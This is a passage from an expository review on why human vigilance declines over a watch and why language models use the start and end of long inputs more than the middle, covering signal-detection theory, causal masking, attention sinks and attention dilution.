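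The number of tasks may also be the wrong measure of demand. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025), 123 people detected targets while doing a tracking task based on driving. How their performance changed over time depended on the performance measure and how often targets appeared.

Depletion theorists' second line of evidence is that, in many experiments, performance declined more steeply when observers had to remember a standard, as if memory used up a resource of its own. Gartenberg and colleagues suspected that the time limit on responses caused the steeper decline. Comparing an event with something in memory takes longer than comparing two things on a screen, so if everyone slows down during a watch, more responses in the memory task will miss the deadline and count as errors.

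Gartenberg and colleagues tested whether having to remember the signal makes the decline steeper. They first adjusted how long pairs of colored letters stayed on screen until each of 57 students performed at the same level. The students then watched the pairs for 40 minutes. One group looked for any mismatch in letter or color, and the other had to remember that a red "p" with a blue "d" was the signal. The memory group declined more steeply only when the analysis imposed a response deadline. Without it, both groups declined similarly, so there was no need to assume that a separate memory resource had run out.

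The theory's deeper problem is that it rarely specifies what runs out. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* (2024), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, notes this criticism and instead treats fatigue as a change in self-regulation. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a more concrete model, in which active brain cells use up the available glucose and can then draw on a reserve of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, if the task justifies using it. The reserve might explain why some researchers have found no effect of low blood sugar on sustained attention. It also makes the model harder to refute, because the brain's use of the reserve could explain either a decline or the absence of one.

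### Losing control of attention

In 2015, David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed that the supply of attention stays constant during a task. Their resource-control theory holds that mind wandering is the default state, and that keeping attention on a dull task requires executive control, the ability to hold on to a goal and resist distractions. As control weakens over time, a growing share of attention goes to unrelated thoughts. The theory could explain both why a task feels like hard work and why people drift away from it. The three researchers later challenged the evidence that observers lose sensitivity.

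People report more mind wandering as a task goes on. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that mindlessness theory does not fully explain this, because it accounts for why attention leaves the task but not why it turns to unrelated thoughts. In *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering*, reports of mind wandering during a reaction-time task rose from the first block to the second and then leveled off. Detections on a typical watch follow a similar pattern in reverse, falling steeply at first and then more slowly.

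Mind wandering could increase as performance falls by coincidence, so a stronger test is whether the people who drift most also decline most. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) gave 310 students a ten-minute online task. Digits appeared one at a time, and students had to press a key for every digit except 3, which appeared about 5 percent of the time. The task paused 15 times for students to rate how far their attention had been from it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 1.44 in the first third of the task to 1.82 in the last, while accuracy fell by about 7 percent. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two rates of change.

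This is good evidence that mind wandering and the decline occur together, but not that a loss of control causes either. Mind wandering could cause errors, or people could let their minds wander after noticing they were doing badly. The theory requires executive control itself to weaken over time.

Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, tested this in data from 617 people who had done the three-task version of the arrow experiment for 33 minutes. They measured control by how much slower and less accurate people were when the surrounding arrows pointed the opposite way from the middle one. This interference grew with time on task, so control weakened, and people detected fewer of the displaced arrows. Detection fell more steeply in the third of participants whose control declined most than in the third whose control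 stayed stable or improved. The same pattern appeared in a separate sample of 340 people.

But the link was weak. The correlation between the change in control and the change in hits was −0.14, so one accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the other. The measure of change in control was unreliable, which could hide a stronger relationship. Still, hits also fell among people whose control did not decline, and measurement error seems unlikely to explain all of that. Luna and colleagues concluded that other causes must contribute. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people who first did a task intended to weaken their executive control declined no faster on a vigilance task than people who had not.

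Lapses much shorter than a daydream can also produce a decline. The Air Force paper builds on a computer model in which processing stops for tens of milliseconds at a time. These gaps, called microlapses, become more frequent with time on task. A few only slow a response, but many in a row can make the observer miss the event. In the reaction-time data used by the model's developers, the share of responses slower than half a second rose from 1 percent early in the task to more than 5 percent by the end. Gartenberg and colleagues' eye-tracking data also fit the model. Delays grew most in the later stages of each event, after people had looked at the letters and were about to respond, as expected if one gap makes another more likely.

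Explanations based on mind wandering also have trouble accounting for declines in animals. Klein and Feltmate describe a decline in jumping spiders that closely resembles the human one, and caffeine reduced it. Spiders presumably do not daydream. Mind wandering may be the human form of a more general loss of engagement, or spiders and people may decline for different reasons.

### When the watch is no longer worth the effort

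Robert Kurzban and colleagues suggested in 2013 that people lose interest in a task when their attention could be better used elsewhere. The opportunity cost of attending to one activity is the value of the best alternative. On a dull watch, the value of continuing tends to fall while the value of doing something else rises, and the observer feels this shift as boredom. People need not be aware of making the comparison. Economists formalize a similar trade-off as rational inattention.

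Resource-control theory attributes drifting to a failure of control, whereas the opportunity-cost view holds that control is working and has directed attention to something more rewarding. The practical difference is that, on the opportunity-cost view, a better reason to keep watching should reduce the decline without any rest. Luna and colleagues cite some evidence for this. In one experiment, an unexpected payment after an hour partly restored performance, and in another, the prospect of losing a large sum for an error reduced the decline. Money should not help if the supply of attention is completely exhausted. A defender of depletion could reply that people had been holding some attention back, but then the decline up to that point was at least partly due to how they chose to use it.

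Drody, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Inattention over time-on-task*, varied students' motivation by random assignment. The students watched a series of letters for about 20 minutes and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one before it. They could also turn on a video about magic at any time. The experimenters gave half of them ordinary instructions and told the other half that they could leave the hour-long session early, with full credit, if they did well enough.

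The first study took place in a laboratory, with 157 students in the analysis. Hits fell more slowly in the group that hoped to leave early than in the control group. This group also used the video much less, for a median of 15 of the 468 letters, compared with about 212 in the control group. The second study took place online, with 284 students in the analysis, and hits again fell more slowly in the group that could leave early. Students rated their motivation throughout. Both groups began with similar motivation and lost some of it, but the group that could leave early lost it more slowly.

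Because participants were randomly assigned, this is stronger evidence that motivation affects performance than a correlation would be. However, the effect was small, and performance still declined. Some of the benefit may also have come from resisting the video, a temptation that Mackworth's observers did not have. The researchers also excluded people who performed very badly. In the online study, this removed 38 percent of the control group but only 29 percent of the motivated group. If many of the excluded controls had stopped trying, the benefit of motivation could be larger than reported.

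In Schwartzman and colleagues' experiment, students who said they were more motivated or interested showed smaller increases in mind wandering and response time variability over the ten minutes, but their accuracy fell just as fast as other students'. The students gave these ratings after the task, so those whose minds had wandered may well have concluded that they were not very motivated. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, interpret this study and Drody's as evidence that motivation explains the decline better than depleted capacity does. Drody's experiments support that interpretation better, since motivation in Schwartzman's study was not related to a smaller drop in accuracy.

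Motivation clearly affects how fast people decline, but the evidence suggests that it does not reliably prevent the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people checking mammograms for cancer did not become less sensitive over time, and they suggest that the high stakes may be why. But wartime radar operators declined despite high stakes. Hemmerich and colleagues also report that in one experiment, rewards during a watch improved performance only briefly.

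### Learning that signals are rare

The explanations so far concern attention, and they account for lapses more naturally than for a stricter criterion. But even fully attentive observers should become reluctant to report signals if they learn that signals are rare. In the 1950s, James Deese suggested that observers keep a running average of how often signals have come and use it to predict when more will come.

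It is possible to calculate how strict an observer should be. Suppose that correct responses cost nothing, a false alarm costs C_F and a miss costs C_M. After seeing an event, the observer judges that it was a signal with probability q. Reporting it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_F, because it may not have been a signal. Saying nothing has an expected cost of q × C_M, because it may have been one. The observer should report a signal when saying nothing would cost more:

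q / (1 − q) > C_F / C_M

The left side is the odds that the event was a signal. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before the observer looked, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, L. Here p is the signal probability, and L is how many times more likely the evidence would be from a signal than from a non-signal. Substituting this and rearranging gives the rule to report a signal when L exceeds

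β = ((1 − p) / p) × (C_F / C_M)

This β is the best criterion, expressed as a likelihood ratio. The first factor makes the observer stricter when signals are rare, and the second makes the observer more lenient when misses have serious consequences. When the evidence is normally distributed, as in the earlier formulas, β corresponds to a criterion of c = ln β / d′.

The table shows how an observer with a d′ of 2 would perform with the best criterion over 1,000 events, 20 of which are signals.

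| Cost of a miss | β | c | Hit rate | Signals caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 49 | 1.95 | 17% | 3 of 20 | 2 |
| 49 times a false alarm | 1 | 0 | 84% | 17 of 20 | 155 |

When a miss and a false alarm are equally serious, the ideal observer misses five signals in six. This makes the fewest errors possible, though it looks like negligence: about 18 per 1,000 events, compared with 20 for an observer who never responds. Catching most of the signals means accepting about nine false alarms for every hit, which is worthwhile only if a miss is much more serious than a false alarm.

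A strict criterion produces a decline only if observers begin with a more lenient one, which they may do if they expect too many signals at first. Practice can encourage this. In Gartenberg and colleagues' experiment, signals made up 25 percent of events in training but only 3.3 percent in the main task. With equal costs and a d′ of 2, an ideal observer who still expected the training rate would catch 67 percent of signals. After learning the true rate, the same observer would catch 25 percent. (These percentages illustrate the formula and are not the experiment's results.)

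Real observers don't seem to follow the ideal rule exactly. According to Klein and Feltmate, Craig proposed that people adjust their criterion until they report about as many signals as there are. In 30 published studies, Craig found strong support for the idea that people report too many signals at first and then move toward the true number. An observer who did this in the example above, with a d′ of 2 and signals on 2 percent of events, would settle at a c of about 1.25 and catch 40 percent of the signals, which is more than the ideal observer catches when misses and false alarms count equally.

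Without feedback, this process could reinforce itself. Observers cannot count the signals they miss, so a strict criterion makes signals seem rarer than they are, which gives observers reason to become stricter still. Feedback would break the cycle by revealing the missed signals. Urging people to pay attention would not help them learn how common signals are, which may be why it failed on Mackworth's clock.

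Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun tested the effect of signal probability directly in 1969. Every two seconds, their observers saw a row of six disks, and the signal was a row in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. Signals made up between 2 and 36 percent of events, depending on the condition. With equal costs, the best β falls from 49 to 1.8 over that range. As expected, observers reported more signals where signals were more common, both correctly and by mistake. (Klein and Feltmate describe the criterion as becoming more conservative as signals became more common, but a rise in both hits and false alarms means the reverse.)

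The criterion also became slightly stricter over time, especially when signals were rare, while d′ did not change. Both results fit with observers learning the signal probability, since those given the fewest signals would have had to correct their expectations the most.

Other evidence suggests that making signals more common does not remove the decline. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) had 56 people watch a stream of images and respond when one stayed on screen longer than usual. These longer images made up 10, 15 or 20 percent of the total. People responded more often when longer images were more common, but their detection rate still fell over time. The range was narrow (the best β fell only from 9 to 4, if misses and false alarms are equally bad), so a larger change might have had more effect. Measured d′ also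 fell. A change in expectation cannot cause that, but lapses could, because the experiment recorded a failure to respond as a "no."

Expectation can therefore explain why observers become stricter and why they stop guessing "signal" when they know they have missed an event, but not why they miss the event. It also does not explain recovery after a rest, because an observer who has learned that signals are rare still knows it half an hour later. The radar operators must also have known before takeoff that submarines were rare, so they had little to learn about their rarity during the watch.

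At least one other process must cause the lapses, and a rest or even a telephone call must be able to partly reverse it. A gradual loss of engagement, which motivation can slow, fits the effects of the call and of reward better than depletion of attention does. Depletion better explains why resting helped more than switching to another task. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory proposed so far accounts for the whole decrement, and they expect more from models of how several causes interact.

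## Why a language model uses the start and end of its input more than the middle

The explanations for the human decline all involve something that changes while a person keeps working. A language model that answers one question about one long text is not monitoring anything over time, yet its answer can depend on where the relevant sentence appears in the text. The cause must lie in the model's design or training, and there is good evidence for both.

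### The original experiment

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave language models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came after 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. One passage contained the answer. The others came from a search system and were closely related to the question but did not answer it. Liu and colleagues moved the passage with the answer to different places in the list and counted how often the model's reply contained a correct answer.

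The table shows the results with 20 documents, which came to about 3,000 tokens. Scores are rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Answer in 1st document | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76% | 57% | 54% | 55% | 63% |
| Claude-1.3 | 60% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 54% | 52% | 52% | 53% | 56% |
| LongChat-13B | 69% | 57% | 55% | 53% | 55% |

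GPT-3.5-Turbo's results form the U-shaped curve that made the experiment famous. The model answered 56.1 percent of the questions correctly with no documents, using what it had learned in training, and 88.3 percent when given only the document containing the answer. When given twenty documents with the answer in the tenth, it did slightly worse than with none.

The other models varied less. Claude-1.3's scores at its best and worst positions were only about 4 points apart, and LongChat-13B did much better at the start than in the middle but almost no better at the end. Even in 2023, the depth and shape of the curve depended heavily on the model.

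A model might favor the first document because search engines put the best result first. To check this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the other documents and told the models that the order was random. The advantage of being first shrank slightly, but the U-shaped curve remained. It also remained when they replaced the related documents with random ones, which should have been easier to dismiss.

In another test, the models had to look up one entry in a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the entry appeared, while a longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored as low as 45.6 percent at some positions. When the question came both before and after the list, that version scored 100 percent. This suggests that part of the difficulty was processing the list before knowing which code to look for. But repeating the question made little difference in the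 test with documents, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

### How early text gains influence

Nearly all chatbots run on a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. In most of these models, each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. This restriction, called the causal mask, suits a model that writes from left to right, but it also gives early tokens an advantage that grows from layer to layer.

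A three-token text shows why. If all the tokens match equally well, attention averages them. After one layer, the first position holds only the first token, the second holds half of the first token and half of the second, and the third holds an equal mix of all three. When the next layer averages these positions, the first token reaches the third position directly, through the second position, and through the mix that the third position already held. The first token's share of the third position is now (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61 percent.

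The table shows how much each token contributes to the last position, where the model produces the next token.

| Layers | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two, with half of each position's content carried over unchanged | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a model made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as layers are added, whatever the text is about. Real models have dozens of layers but still use later tokens. One reason is the residual connection, which adds a layer's result to what a position already holds instead of replacing it. The bottom row of the table includes this carry-over. The last token now contributes most, because much of it stays where it was,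 and the middle token contributes least, which gives a U shape with only three tokens and two layers.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the same pattern for long texts. Let x be how far through the text a token is, from 0 to 1, and H the number of layers. Without residual connections, the token's influence on the last position is proportional to

[ln(1/x)]^(H−1) / (H−1)!

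With one layer, a token's influence is the same at every position. With two, a token 1 percent of the way into the text has more than six times the influence of one halfway through. Residual connections sharply increase the influence of the last token.

Chowdhury then tested Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, before training, when its weights were still random. The influence of its input tokens already formed a U-shaped curve, which was almost identical with and without the model's usual method of encoding position. After training, the curve kept its overall shape but had added spikes where one document ended and another began. This is strong evidence that the model's design creates some unevenness before the model has learned anything.

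However, the formula cannot explain the whole curve that Liu and colleagues found. Even with residual connections, it predicts no rise in influence toward the end of the text, except at the very last token. In Liu's experiment, the question came after the documents, so the last token was not part of any document. Residual connections alone therefore cannot explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with the answer in document 20 than in document 10. Chowdhury describes training as spreading the last token's advantage to earlier tokens, which would help explain the difference.

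### How nearby text gains influence

A position encoding makes attention depend on where tokens are, and the common types tend to favor nearby tokens. The simplest to follow is ALiBi, used in MPT-30B, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score equal to a fixed slope m times the distance in tokens. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so each extra token of distance shrinks the weight by the same factor. With a slope of 0.01, a token 100 places back gets 37 percent of the weight of an equally good match at the current position, and a token 500 places back gets less than 1 percent.

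Llama and Qwen models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position. If two tokens match well side by side, their vectors point in increasingly different directions as the tokens move apart, so their attention score falls. Wu and colleagues show that this happens when a model relies on the parts of the encoding that rotate slowly, and that the resulting preference for nearby text is much weaker than ALiBi's.

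Within a layer, then, position encoding favors recent tokens, while the causal mask favors early ones as layers accumulate. For ALiBi, Wu and colleagues estimate that a token has the most influence at a distance of

t / (e^m − 1)

where t is the number of layers. With 24 layers and a slope of 0.01, this is about 2,400 tokens back. Doubling the layers doubles the distance, and a steeper slope shortens it. But this describes a single peak rather than a U, because the calculation leaves out residual connections.

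In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proposed a theory in which the causal mask shifts influence toward the start of the input, while residual connections and position encodings shift it toward the end. In ten trained models, they measured how much each layer carried over unchanged and how much it mixed between tokens, and used this to predict each token's influence on the next word. They then measured the actual influence by calculating how much a tiny change to each token would affect the model's prediction.

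Across 30 combinations of models and texts, the predictions had an average error of 0.09, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means that all the influence was at the wrong end of the text. A theory that included only attention had an error of 0.62. Chowdhury objects that Herasimchyk measured trained models, so the results cannot show what the design does by itself. That is a fair objection to attributing the pattern to the design alone, but it does not affect the accuracy of the predictions, and Chowdhury's untrained model provides some of the missing evidence.

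The pattern also depends little on meaning. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position mattered at every layer of four models as they processed ten words at a time. Scrambling the words hardly changed the results. Recent positions mattered more in later layers. This is compatible with the growing advantage of early tokens, because by then information from early tokens has already moved into later positions, and the model makes its prediction from the last one.

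The main weakness of these architectural studies is that they measure how much a token influences a prediction, not whether the model answers correctly. A token can affect a prediction without helping the model answer a question, and a small influence may be enough to retrieve a fact. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to retrieval for future work, and Chowdhury does not claim that influence directly measures accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues also took most of their measurements on texts of only 256 tokens.

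Changing a trained model's position encoding affects its answers. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that adjusting the rotation to suit the question raised average accuracy by 2.4 to 8.9 points on four models. Most of the gain was on tests of finding information, while accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks stayed about the same. These averages support a causal role for position encoding but do not show how much of the gain came from the middle of the text.

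### Training for early and recent information

A model's design may make it favor certain positions in its input, but training can strengthen or counteract that tendency. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Lost in the Middle* by training two sizes of GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on two tasks from research on human memory. The tasks used lists of 64 nouns.

In the free recall task, the model had to output every word, in any order, so all positions counted equally. In the running span task, it had to output only the last one to seven words. The final word was therefore always needed, while the seventh word from the end was needed only one time in seven if each number was equally likely.

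Free recall produced primacy, mainly in the order of recall. The models remembered nearly all the words but tended to start with the first and continue in sequence, as people often do. Running span produced recency. When the models learned both tasks, the two GPT-2 models remembered the start and end of the list better than the middle. Llama-3.2 1B still made almost no errors, but it began recalling from both ends.

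Salvatore and colleagues also had the models fill in missing stretches of symbol sequences, a task closer to ordinary training, to see whether the result depended on the memory tasks. A U-shaped curve appeared when some of the missing stretches could come from anywhere and others came mostly from near the end. The curve was again much shallower for Llama.

Model design also mattered. An older type of network that processes its input strictly from left to right favored the first word in free recall, but T5, whose input tokens can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, learned the task without doing so. Primacy therefore seems to require both a task that covers the whole list and a model that reads in one direction.

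Liu and colleagues had already found a related result with Flan-UL2, another model that can use its input in both directions. Its scores at the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those in its training. On longer inputs it did worse in the middle, so reading in both directions evidently did not prevent the problem.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find a matching item among eight, varying where the match appeared in the training data. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, the networks favored early items, and adding layers strengthened this bias. When the match was always first or last, two-layer networks with position encodings did worst on items in the middle. None of the other training patterns they tried produced this dip in the middle. Without a position encoding, a network with a causal mask learned to favor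 the start but could not learn to favor the end.

In larger models, further training can make the U shallower. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows one model, Hunyuan-A13B, during further training on long texts. On inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model initially had the most trouble finding a sentence hidden 30 to 80 percent of the way through. Further training substantially reduced that difficulty.

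The architectural account explains why a model can favor certain positions before training, and the training experiments explain why models with the same basic design can end up with different curves. Salvatore's GPT-2 models showed primacy, recency or a U depending on their task, so poor use of the middle should not be treated as an unavoidable result of the transformer design. But Salvatore's word lists are a simplified substitute for ordinary text, and nobody has shown which mixture of demands in ordinary text causes the U in a commercial model.

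### Attention sinks

In many trained models, the first few tokens receive a large share of attention even when they carry little meaning. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to one. When no token is relevant to one of the parallel attention calculations, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is available to every later position.

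Wu and colleagues cite experiments that support this explanation. Replacing the usual attention formula with one that allows weights of zero reduces the sinks. When a model can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, the sink still forms at the first token of the whole text rather than at the start of each span the model can attend to. This fits the theory that early tokens gain importance by passing information through many layers.

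A sink does not obviously help a model use early information, since attending to a meaningless first token does not help it use a fact in the first document. Salvatore and colleagues tested whether sinks matter by disrupting the layers that contained strong ones. Free recall got worse, especially for items at the start of the list, and the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve in the combined task, but performance on the running span task hardly changed.

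Disrupting whole layers could also have damaged unrelated processing in those layers. To check for this, the researchers disrupted attention to other positions and found that performance fell only near those positions, whereas disrupting attention to the first token hurt recall across the list. Sinks therefore seem to support retrieval of the entire list, not just its beginning. On the symbol-filling task, though, the disruption had no significant effect on Llama when the missing stretches came equally from all positions, so the importance of sinks varies with the model and the task.

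### The closer human parallel is remembering a list

People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, which psychologists call the serial position effect. In a 1962 experiment, Bennet Murdock presented people with lists of 10 to 40 unrelated words, one word every one or two seconds, and asked them to recall as many as they could in any order. They recalled the first three or four words and roughly the last eight more often than the words in between, which they recalled at a fairly even rate.

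List recall resembles Liu's experiment much more than Mackworth's clock test does. People receive all the material before retrieving some of it, and their success depends on where each item was. Observers in a vigilance task have no list to remember, and their detection rate does not recover for the last few signals. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better on the last of 20 documents than on those in the middle, but it should have done worst on the last if its performance declined over the input as an observer's does over a watch.

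People also remember the first and last words of a list better than the middle, but mostly for different reasons. They have more time to rehearse the first words, and the last words are still in short-term memory when recall begins. In 1966, Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz showed that counting for 30 seconds before recalling a list removed the advantage of the last words but not that of the first. A language model does not need to rehearse, and the middle of its context is still available when it answers. Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped pattern surprising because attention can in principle retrieve any token.

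Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a model may come to favor the start and end of its input because it is trained under demands similar to those on human memory. People often need recent information again in news, email and social media, so it is useful for memory to favor it. When someone has to recall a whole list, starting at the beginning can be efficient. These shared demands would explain why the curves for people and models look alike, even if the two store information differently.

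### How much of the effect remains

By October 2026, the largest models showed only small position effects on the 20-document test. Li, Li and colleagues repeated the test with 500 questions in each of four languages in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions when tested without extended reasoning.

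| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English is about 10 questions out of 500. Some of that may be chance, since the best of five scores will nearly always be higher than the worst even if position has no effect. The gap is much smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points, but Claude-1.3 had a gap of only about 4 points in 2023. Li and colleagues also used random documents as distractors, whereas Liu's main test used related ones.

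The curves became nearly flat when models used extended reasoning, writing out their thinking before answering. The researchers tested this on only two DeepSeek models. They examined 65 questions on which reasoning helped and attributed about two-thirds of the improvement to the model's comparing conflicting documents and picking out the relevant one. Reasoning may also help because the model restates information from the middle close to where it will write its answer.

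On a different kind of task, models can still score much lower when the relevant text is in the middle. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school math problem either in the middle or at the end of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of unanswered math problems, four recent models scored 16 to 56 points lower with the problem in the middle, even though three of them used extended reasoning. At 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 percent with the problem at the end and 68 percent with it in the middle. When the surrounding problems came with worked solutions, its score dropped by only 2 points at that length.

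These models had to work out which problem to solve, not just retrieve a fact. When the target problem was in the middle, 76 percent of five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end. Adding a copy of the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token input restored accuracy to within 4 points of its usual level for problems at the end. Zhang and colleagues did not test the start of the input, so their results cannot show whether accuracy follows a U-shaped curve or rises steadily toward the end. A 56-point loss is clear even with 50 problems per condition, but small differences are uncertain.

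Other recent tests give mixed results. *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance* (2026) concludes that newer models have largely overcome the problem. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no loss in the middle when each fact has a unique identifier, even with Claude's context window 97.5 percent full. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 found facts at nearly every position, while Claude-4.5-haiku's accuracy on questions that required inference fell to almost 50 percent in the middle.

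The shape of the curve also varies with the material. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models with questions about computer code, most models favored the end, especially when the code was in COBOL, an old business language. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test, models did worst in the middle on questions about words and paragraphs, but best there when choosing a missing sentence. The researchers suspect that models relied on superficial clues in the sentence task rather than understanding the middle any better.

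The effect also appears when a model has to detect mistakes, a task closer to monitoring. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), GPT-4o judged long answers that contained errors and was less accurate when the error was in the middle than at the beginning or end. A different type of model, trained only to score answers, was more accurate the later the error came.

The same effect can look large or small depending on how researchers summarize the curve. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) divided medical records into tenths and found accuracy of 59.5 percent in the best tenth and 37.6 percent in the worst, a gap of 21.9 points. But average accuracy in the middle 40 percent of the records was only 2.0 points lower than in the rest, partly because the worst tenth was 70 to 80 percent of the way through, outside that middle band. Averaging over broad regions can therefore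 hide a weak spot, and comparing only the best and worst positions can exaggerate random variation.

### What short inputs cannot settle

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, found that the effect of position on accuracy changes as the context window fills. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and put the relevant text at the start, middle or end of the input. When the input filled no more than about half the window, models did worst with the text in the middle. Beyond that, the start lost its advantage but the end kept it, so accuracy generally improved the closer the text was to the end.

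This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Researchers who tested inputs of a few thousand tokens usually found the U-shaped pattern, while some who used about 100,000 tokens did not. In *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally favored text near the end and often did better with information in the middle than at the start.

Some questions in Veseli's test required the model only to find a stated fact, while others required it to draw a conclusion from that fact. When a model found the fact, the fact's position had much less effect on whether the model reached the right conclusion. This suggests that position mainly affects whether a model finds the information, although this correlation cannot prove it.

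The reason the change comes at half the window is less clear. Veseli and colleagues suggest that models may be trained on more short texts than long ones, or that the U may reflect patterns more common in short texts. If so, the change could depend on how unusual an input's length was in training, and half the window would be only a rough indicator of that. Their models were also older and much smaller than the largest ones Li and colleagues tested, so the same threshold may not apply to newer systems.

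The 20-document test is too short to show whether newer models use the start, middle and end of a long input equally well. In Liu's version, the documents came to about 3,000 tokens, which would fill 0.3 percent of a million-token window. The shortest inputs in Veseli's study filled 6 percent. A model with small gaps in accuracy between positions at 3,000 tokens could have larger gaps at hundreds of thousands. Even if its accuracy stayed equal across positions, it could fall at all of them as the input grows.

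## Why longer input lowers accuracy wherever the information sits

A model may miss a fact in a long text even if the fact is in the best possible position. One likely reason is dilution. The total attention weight is fixed, so every extra token can reduce the share that goes to the relevant one.

### One relevant token against many

Suppose the relevant token scores g points higher than each of n competitors, and the competitors all score the same. After the model takes exponentials, the relevant token counts e^g times as much as any single competitor, so its weight is

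w = e^g / (e^g + n)

A lead of 10 makes e^g about 22,000. That easily beats 1,000 competitors but not a million.

| Competitors | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for half the weight | Lead needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 13.8 | 16.0 |

The relevant token gets half the weight when e^g = n, so it needs a lead of g = ln n. Each tenfold increase in length raises the required lead by 2.3 points. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for competitors with unequal scores. In the worst case, the relevant token needs a lead of ln[n(1 − ε)/ε] over its strongest competitor to get at least a share 1 − ε of the weight.

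In real text, competing tokens have different scores, and those that score closest to the relevant token take nearly all the attention weight it loses. A million tokens that score 20 points below the relevant one together take only 0.2 percent of the weight, whereas a hundred tokens that score 2 points below it take 93 percent.

Bansal and colleagues also tested small Qwen3 models on finding a single bug in 5 to 10,000 lines of code and on finding the one faulty entry in a bank log of 25 to 500 transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the input grew. Writing out reasoning helped with short inputs but made little difference with long ones. The researchers argue this is because each reasoning token gathers information through the same diluted attention, so it can't recover a fact that receives almost no weight.

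They then briefly retrained the part of the model that determines what each position looks for, on the document in question. This raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-text benchmarks, which supports the idea that poor attention scores were part of the problem. The bank log is weaker evidence for dilution, because a longer log also contains more arithmetic to check.

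### How models can resist dilution

The formula describes a single attention head, one of the many attention calculations that a model runs in parallel. One head with a large lead may be enough to retrieve a fact, even if the other heads spread their attention thinly. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) puts the share of heads responsible for retrieval at about 1 to 2 percent. Training can also produce larger leads, and only 6.9 more points offset an increase from 1,000 competitors to a million.

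Another option is to multiply all the scores by a number, β, that grows with the length of the text, so the lead becomes βg. Some Qwen models set β to about ln n divided by the logarithm of the training length. If the model in the table had trained with 1,000 competitors, β would be 2 with a million. The lead would rise from 10 to 20, and the relevant token would get 99.8 percent of the weight instead of 2 percent.

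Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyzed a simplified model and found that the multiplier β should grow as ln n. Too little scaling makes the tokens' contents nearly identical, and too much makes each token attend only to itself. But other researchers had derived or used multipliers that grow as the square root or the square of ln n.

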